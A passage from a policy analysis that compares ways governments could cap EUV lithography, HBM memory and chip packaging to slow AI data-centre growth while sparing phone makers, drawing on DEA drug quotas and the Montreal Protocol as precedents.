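It is much harder to justify calling the delay a benefit if the cap is short. Chipmakers and ASML have already planned machines and masks into the early 2030s, and much of the research behind them is done. If a cap began in 2027 and lasted three years, the research ASML abandoned would mostly have been for machines due in the mid-2030s or later. AI companies would therefore have nearly the same machines during the cap as without it, and phone buyers would be harmed by slower progress after governments had lifted it.

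## How precise a cap can be and still be enforced

Governments could write a cap that counts only scanners, or one that treats a phone processor differently from an AI accelerator made on the same machine. The more precise cap would spare more phones, but inspectors would have more to check and companies would have more ways to cheat.

The table compares five designs for a cap. It uses the earlier estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centres needs 2 million EUV exposures and that chipmakers make about 130 million exposures a year, 55 million of them for AI.

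| Design | What inspectors count | Whom governments must trust | Who bears the cost | What one error does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain delivery cap | New scanners, and perhaps upgrades | ASML and the governments that license its exports | Everyone who would have bought the extra chips | One hidden scanner could supply 0.3 gigawatts a year |
| Plain use cap | All exposures | Whoever reads the scanners' counters | All buyers, starting with those least able to pay | A 1% undercount allows 0.65 gigawatts |
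| Use cap with a reserve for other chips | Exposures for AI and for everything else | Fabs, chip designers and inspectors | Mainly AI companies | A false phone wafer costs phone makers about 500 processors |
| Use cap with exempt products | Exposures for every wafer not proved exempt | Fabs, chip designers and inspectors | Mainly AI companies, and makers of chips that are hard to classify | A false phone wafer adds to AI's supply |
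| Limit on AI chips alone | AI chips, or their memory or packaging | Fabs, memory makers, packaging companies and inspectors | AI companies | A design that passes as a consumer chip escapes the limit |

A delivery cap is the easiest to enforce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates restricting chipmaking equipment and monitoring fabs as possible now, but full control of production only as near-term. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes tracking EUV machines in one tier and EUV masks and blanks in another. A company whose inventory didn't match its declarations could lose access to future equipment, a risk few chipmakers would take to hide one scanner.

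Governments could therefore start with a delivery cap while they prepare a more precise one. Holding deliveries at 65 a year would leave the fleet only about an eighth smaller than planned after two years, so inspectors would have some time to learn to classify chips before phone makers lost much.

A plain use cap is less attractive because someone has to read the counter on every EUV scanner in the world, and the cap still doesn't protect phone buyers.

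The last two designs in the table differ mainly in how they treat unclear cases, such as a server processor of uncertain purpose. A use cap with exemptions counts every exposure against the allowance unless a company shows that the wafer is exempt, so the processor counts, which hurts makers of ordinary servers and PCs. A limit on AI chips alone counts the processor only if inspectors identify it as an AI chip, so unclear cases weaken the limit on AI. The American foundry rule takes the first, stricter approach, which is why it has delayed phone chips.

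### Reserves and exemptions

A reserve sets aside a fixed number of exposures for phones, PCs and ordinary memory, while an exemption lets chipmakers print as many of those chips as they like.

The difference between a reserve and an exemption matters most when someone cheats. Suppose governments reserve 75 million exposures for other chips, and a fab prints AI accelerators but reports them as phone chips. Those exposures come out of the reserve, so phone makers get fewer processors and have a reason to complain. AI companies could take at most 75 million exposures this way. Under an exemption, a fab with spare capacity could print the accelerators in addition to its real phone chips. Phone makers would lose nothing, and few people outside the fab would have a reason to report it.

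But somebody has to choose the size of a reserve. Phones run short if it is too small, even when nobody cheats, and scanners stand idle if it is too large. An exemption adjusts by itself when people want more phones.

A government would probably prefer a reserve if it worried mainly about AI and an exemption if it worried mainly about phones. It could also compromise by exempting phone chips up to a ceiling somewhat above expected demand, which would limit the damage from cheating and leave phone makers room to grow.

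### If a tenth of the phone wafers were for AI

Phone makers were due to receive 437,000 wafers from TSMC's N3 lines in 2026. If 10% of those were really used for AI chips, AI companies would gain 43,700 wafers. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that is enough 3-nanometre logic for about 0.8 gigawatts of data centres. The companies would also need about 135,000 DRAM wafers and packaging, which they would have to take from their own allowance or get by cheating again.

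The next table compares this leak with a plain use cap that cuts every product by a fifth. It assumes that AI companies would otherwise install 28 gigawatts a year and that they can get the memory and packaging.

| Design | AI capacity removed (gigawatts) | N3 phone processors lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain use cap, all products cut by a fifth | 5.6 | 44 million |
| AI cut by a fifth, reserve for phones, no cheating | 5.6 | None |
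| The same reserve, with a tenth of phone wafers going to AI | 4.8 | 22 million |
| AI cut by a fifth, phones exempt, 43,700 false wafers on top of the real ones | 4.8 | None |

Even with this much cheating, the reserve achieves six-sevenths of the intended cut in AI, and phone makers lose half as many N3 processors as they would under the plain cap. The plain cap would also cut phone chips at 5 nanometres, bringing phone makers' total loss under it to roughly 130 to 200 million processors a year.

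Inspectors would probably notice the leak, because deliveries would fall 22 million processors short of what the declared wafers should yield.

Cheating is a bigger problem if it spreads beyond N3 phone chips. The share of a cut in AI exposures that cheating undoes is:

share undone = leakage rate × protected exposures ÷ AI exposures removed

A mild cap on AI needs more accurate inspections than a strict one, because a smaller leak can undo it. Suppose governments cut AI's use by a fifth, which removes 11 million exposures. Other chips take about 75 million. If a tenth of those were diverted to AI chips, AI companies would regain 7.5 million, about two-thirds of what they lost, and diverting 15% would undo the whole cut. If governments halved AI's use instead, removing 27.5 million exposures, 37% would have to be diverted to undo the cut.

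These are upper limits, since AI companies would need the right mix of logic and memory. A falsely labelled wafer of ordinary laptop memory would do little to relieve a shortage of HBM.

### American quotas for controlled medicines

Under a 1970 law, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) limits US production of medicines that people also misuse by setting a yearly ceiling, in grams, for each substance. Within that ceiling, it gives each factory a quota for how much of the ingredient it may make or buy. DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) allows 50.2 million grams of the painkiller oxycodone for sale in 2026.

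Marta Wosińska and Ben Graham (2026), who study drug shortages at Brookings, argue that these quotas make shortages more likely. Patients who take medicines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) compete with people who misuse the drugs for the same fixed amount, and the patients may lose out. A plain EUV cap would create the same kind of competition between phone makers and AI companies.

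Hospitals sometimes run short of injectable opioids, which people rarely misuse. The DEA says that injectables take less than 5% of the relevant quotas, so their shortages don't usually require a higher overall limit. Wosińska and Graham reply that the quota system leaves manufacturers too little slack to recover when a batch fails. A product can therefore run short even when it needs only a small share of the total. Under an EUV cap, makers of cheap phones could run short of chips in the same way.

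The evidence that quotas cause shortages is suggestive but incomplete. *Drug Shortages* (2015), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the DEA missed its deadlines for quota decisions every year from 2001 to 2014. Some manufacturers said late decisions had caused or worsened their shortages. GAO also estimated that 44% of the DEA's quota records for 2011 and 10% of those for 2012 contained errors. In its reply, the DEA pointed out that GAO had not been able to show a causal link between the DEA's management of quotas and the shortages.

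The DEA later fixed much of this. In 2016, it found an error rate of 0.1% in a check of 146 applications, and it generally answered manufacturers within four weeks. Yet in February 2026 the Food and Drug Administration still listed three injectable opioids and several ADHD medicines as in shortage. Late paperwork can't be the whole explanation. Manufacturers have also blamed rising demand, quality problems and a lack of ingredients, according to a 2025 Federal Register notice.

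However that dispute is settled, one lesson for an EUV cap is to keep the number of binding limits small. The DEA was making about 4,000 quota decisions a year for individual factories before it began to divide the quotas by purpose in 2023. Wosińska and Graham found that quotas at one stage of production often don't match those at the next, sometimes within a single factory. They recommend that companies report finer distinctions, such as domestic and export use, without getting a separate quota for each. Fabs could likewise record exposures for phones, PCs, cars and servers separately in their ledgers, while governments enforced only two totals, one for AI and one for everything else.

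A quota can also be adjusted too late for manufacturers to use it before it expires. Making a batch of a drug's active ingredient takes three to four months, and turning it into a finished medicine takes weeks or months more. DEA's *Adjustment to the Aggregate Production Quota for Lisdexamfetamine and d-Amphetamine* (2025), which concerns an ADHD medicine, appeared on 19 September, and quotas expire at the end of the year. Wosińska and Graham would let manufacturers carry unused quota over. A chip can take six months to make, so phone makers would need the same right. But a fab can't store unused scanner time, so the carried-over permission would be of little use if the fab was already full the following year.

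The way governments set the reserve each year could also shrink it. According to Wosińska and Graham, the DEA relies heavily on past sales, which are low in years when manufacturers can't get enough quota. The agency says it also uses forecasts and current information from manufacturers. If governments set each year's reserve for phones at the previous year's use, and delays kept phone makers from using 5% of it each year, the reserve would shrink by 23% in five years. Governments could avoid this by basing the reserve on demand before the shortage.

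For five opioids, the DEA also has to estimate how much people divert to non-medical use and reduce the quota accordingly. It looks for warning signs in prescription records, such as patients who get opioids from three or more prescribers within 90 days, very high doses, and payment in cash. Then it adds reported thefts and losses. For oxycodone in 2026, the estimate is 347,000 grams, or about 0.7% of the final quota. The agency admits that the prescription data aren't conclusive, and they come from states and territories with only about a third of the population.

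This deduction reduces the same total that patients depend on. An EUV cap could take the deduction from the AI allowance instead. If governments wanted AI companies to build no more than 20 gigawatts a year and expected 0.8 gigawatts to leak to them from the phone reserve, they could set the AI allowance at 19.2 gigawatts and leave the reserve unchanged.

Chips are easier to control than medicines in one respect. An accelerator has a different design from a phone processor, while a tablet is the same whether a patient or a dealer buys it. Ordinary DRAM and server processors are much more like medicines, because the buyer decides how to use them. Chips are also harder to control in one respect, because the DEA regulates factories in one country, while several governments would have to agree to raise an EUV cap that was too low. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, the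 United States and China would both have to agree to any change in the yearly limit on AI chips.

### The Montreal Protocol's exemptions

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has both a reserve and an exemption. It phased out chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, but allowed some uses that countries couldn't easily give up.

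Its essential-use rule works like a reserve. A country asks for a certain amount for a certain period, technical experts review the request, and the treaty's members decide. Under criteria from 1992, the use must be necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, and there must be no feasible alternative. The best-known case was asthma inhalers, which used CFCs until manufacturers had developed substitutes.

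Phone processors might fail such a strict test, since fabs can make slower ones without EUV. Governments that wanted to protect ordinary consumers would need a broader and longer-lasting category than "essential". The treaty's members expected essential uses of CFCs to disappear as substitutes arrived, but people will need phones for as long as a cap lasts.

The rule on feedstock is an open-ended exemption. If a factory uses a controlled chemical entirely as an ingredient for another chemical, that amount doesn't count as production, on the reasoning that the process destroys the chemical, so it can't reach the ozone layer. A similar rule for chips would exempt a processor or memory chip only once it was inside a finished phone. That would be a better test than a designer's promise, but not a perfect one, because workshops can salvage parts from finished products, as some in China do with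 graphics cards. Memory on a removable module would need closer checks than memory soldered into a phone.

Both exemptions depend on honest reporting, but scientists can also measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018, they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers then traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. Inspectors of chip fabs would have no such independent measurement of the world's AI chips. The scanners' own counters are more precise than air samples, but they can't detect an accelerator that a fab has labelled as a phone chip.

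### Powers to direct a fab's output

Governments could order fabs to make certain chips when a shortage became serious, instead of reserving capacity in advance. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 lets the European Commission do this through "priority-rated orders". Once EU governments have activated a crisis stage, the Commission can, as a last resort, require certain chipmakers to accept an order at a fair price and put it ahead of their other work. This applies to plants with a special status under the Act and to companies that accepted the possibility of such orders when they took public money.

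The power would do little for phone buyers, because it is meant for critical sectors such as health, energy, transport and defence. It also covers few EUV scanners, because nearly all the scanners used for volume production are outside the EU. The main exception is Intel's plant in Ireland.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gave the US president a broader power to require companies to fill orders for national defence first. As TSMC starts making 3-nanometre chips in Arizona, a power like this could cover more of the chips that phones need. But the US government might use it to put military or AI chips ahead of phone chips.

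Priority orders also work slowly because they affect only new wafers, so they help in a long shortage but not in a sudden one. They delay other customers' wafers too, and if a government made phone or car makers wait, the order would add to the harm that a reserve is supposed to prevent. These powers would be most useful alongside a reserve, for the few hospital or power-grid chips that a general category might overlook.

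### A loose limit on machines and a tighter one on memory

Governments could also combine two limits. A loose limit on EUV would stop total chip production from growing much, while a tighter limit on HBM or advanced packaging would determine how many AI accelerators companies could build.

HBM and packaging are much better targets for a cap than EUV because AI companies use over 90% of both. If a cap cut every user's supply by the same percentage, non-AI users would bear less than a tenth of the loss for HBM, compared with about 58% for EUV exposures.

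The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already includes most of the pieces. They also suggest monitoring EUV machines, but they don't propose a number for either limit.

Suppose governments wanted to hold AI companies to 20 gigawatts a year instead of 28. Each gigawatt needs about 350,000 Rubins with eight stacks of HBM each, so the HBM limit would be 56 million stacks a year of the kind Rubin uses. Governments would do better to set the limit in gigabytes, or in a measure that includes speed, because memory makers could get around a limit on stacks by selling fewer, larger ones.

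The EUV limit could then stay at the present 130 million exposures. AI companies would need 40 million of them, leaving 90 million for everything else, a fifth more than now. The HBM capacity freed by building eight fewer gigawatts could also make enough ordinary DRAM for 200 to 270 million phones with 12 gigabytes each.

Inspectors would have less to classify under this plan. For the EUV limit, they would need only each scanner's total output, not a record of what it printed. For the HBM limit, they would need to watch three companies. The HBM limit would also cover Micron's HBM4, which is made without EUV.

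Packaging would make a weaker second limit. Epoch AI cites estimates that TSMC could process 65,000 to 75,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2025, so there would be far fewer wafers to count than EUV exposures. But AI companies have alternatives to TSMC. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia has used the packaging company Amkor for some of its H200s, and that Google's and Amazon's accelerators are adopting Intel's competing method to different degrees. A packaging limit would have to cover all of these suppliers and any new ones.

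The EUV limit would matter if AI companies got around the HBM limit, for example by using gaming cards or designing accelerators with other memory. As long as other buyers kept their current 75 million exposures, AI companies could get no more than the 55 million they use now. But a plain EUV limit would not guarantee those buyers their share. If the HBM limit failed, AI companies could start to outbid phone makers for scanner time, and governments would need a reserve after all.

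A limit on machines could also help keep the HBM limit enforceable. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should keep the chip supply chain concentrated so that inspectors have fewer plants to monitor. Its minimum proposal is to let chipmaking equipment spread only to places likely to accept future inspections. This would restrict where scanners go more than how many ASML makes, so governments could adopt it without making phones scarcer.

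The hardest choice would be how loose to make the EUV limit. A limit fixed at 130 million exposures would gradually tighten as newer chips needed more exposures. Experience with medicines suggests that governments should leave some slack from the start and schedule increases in advance. But if the limit on HBM failed, each 10% added to the EUV limit would allow AI companies another 6.5 gigawatts a year.
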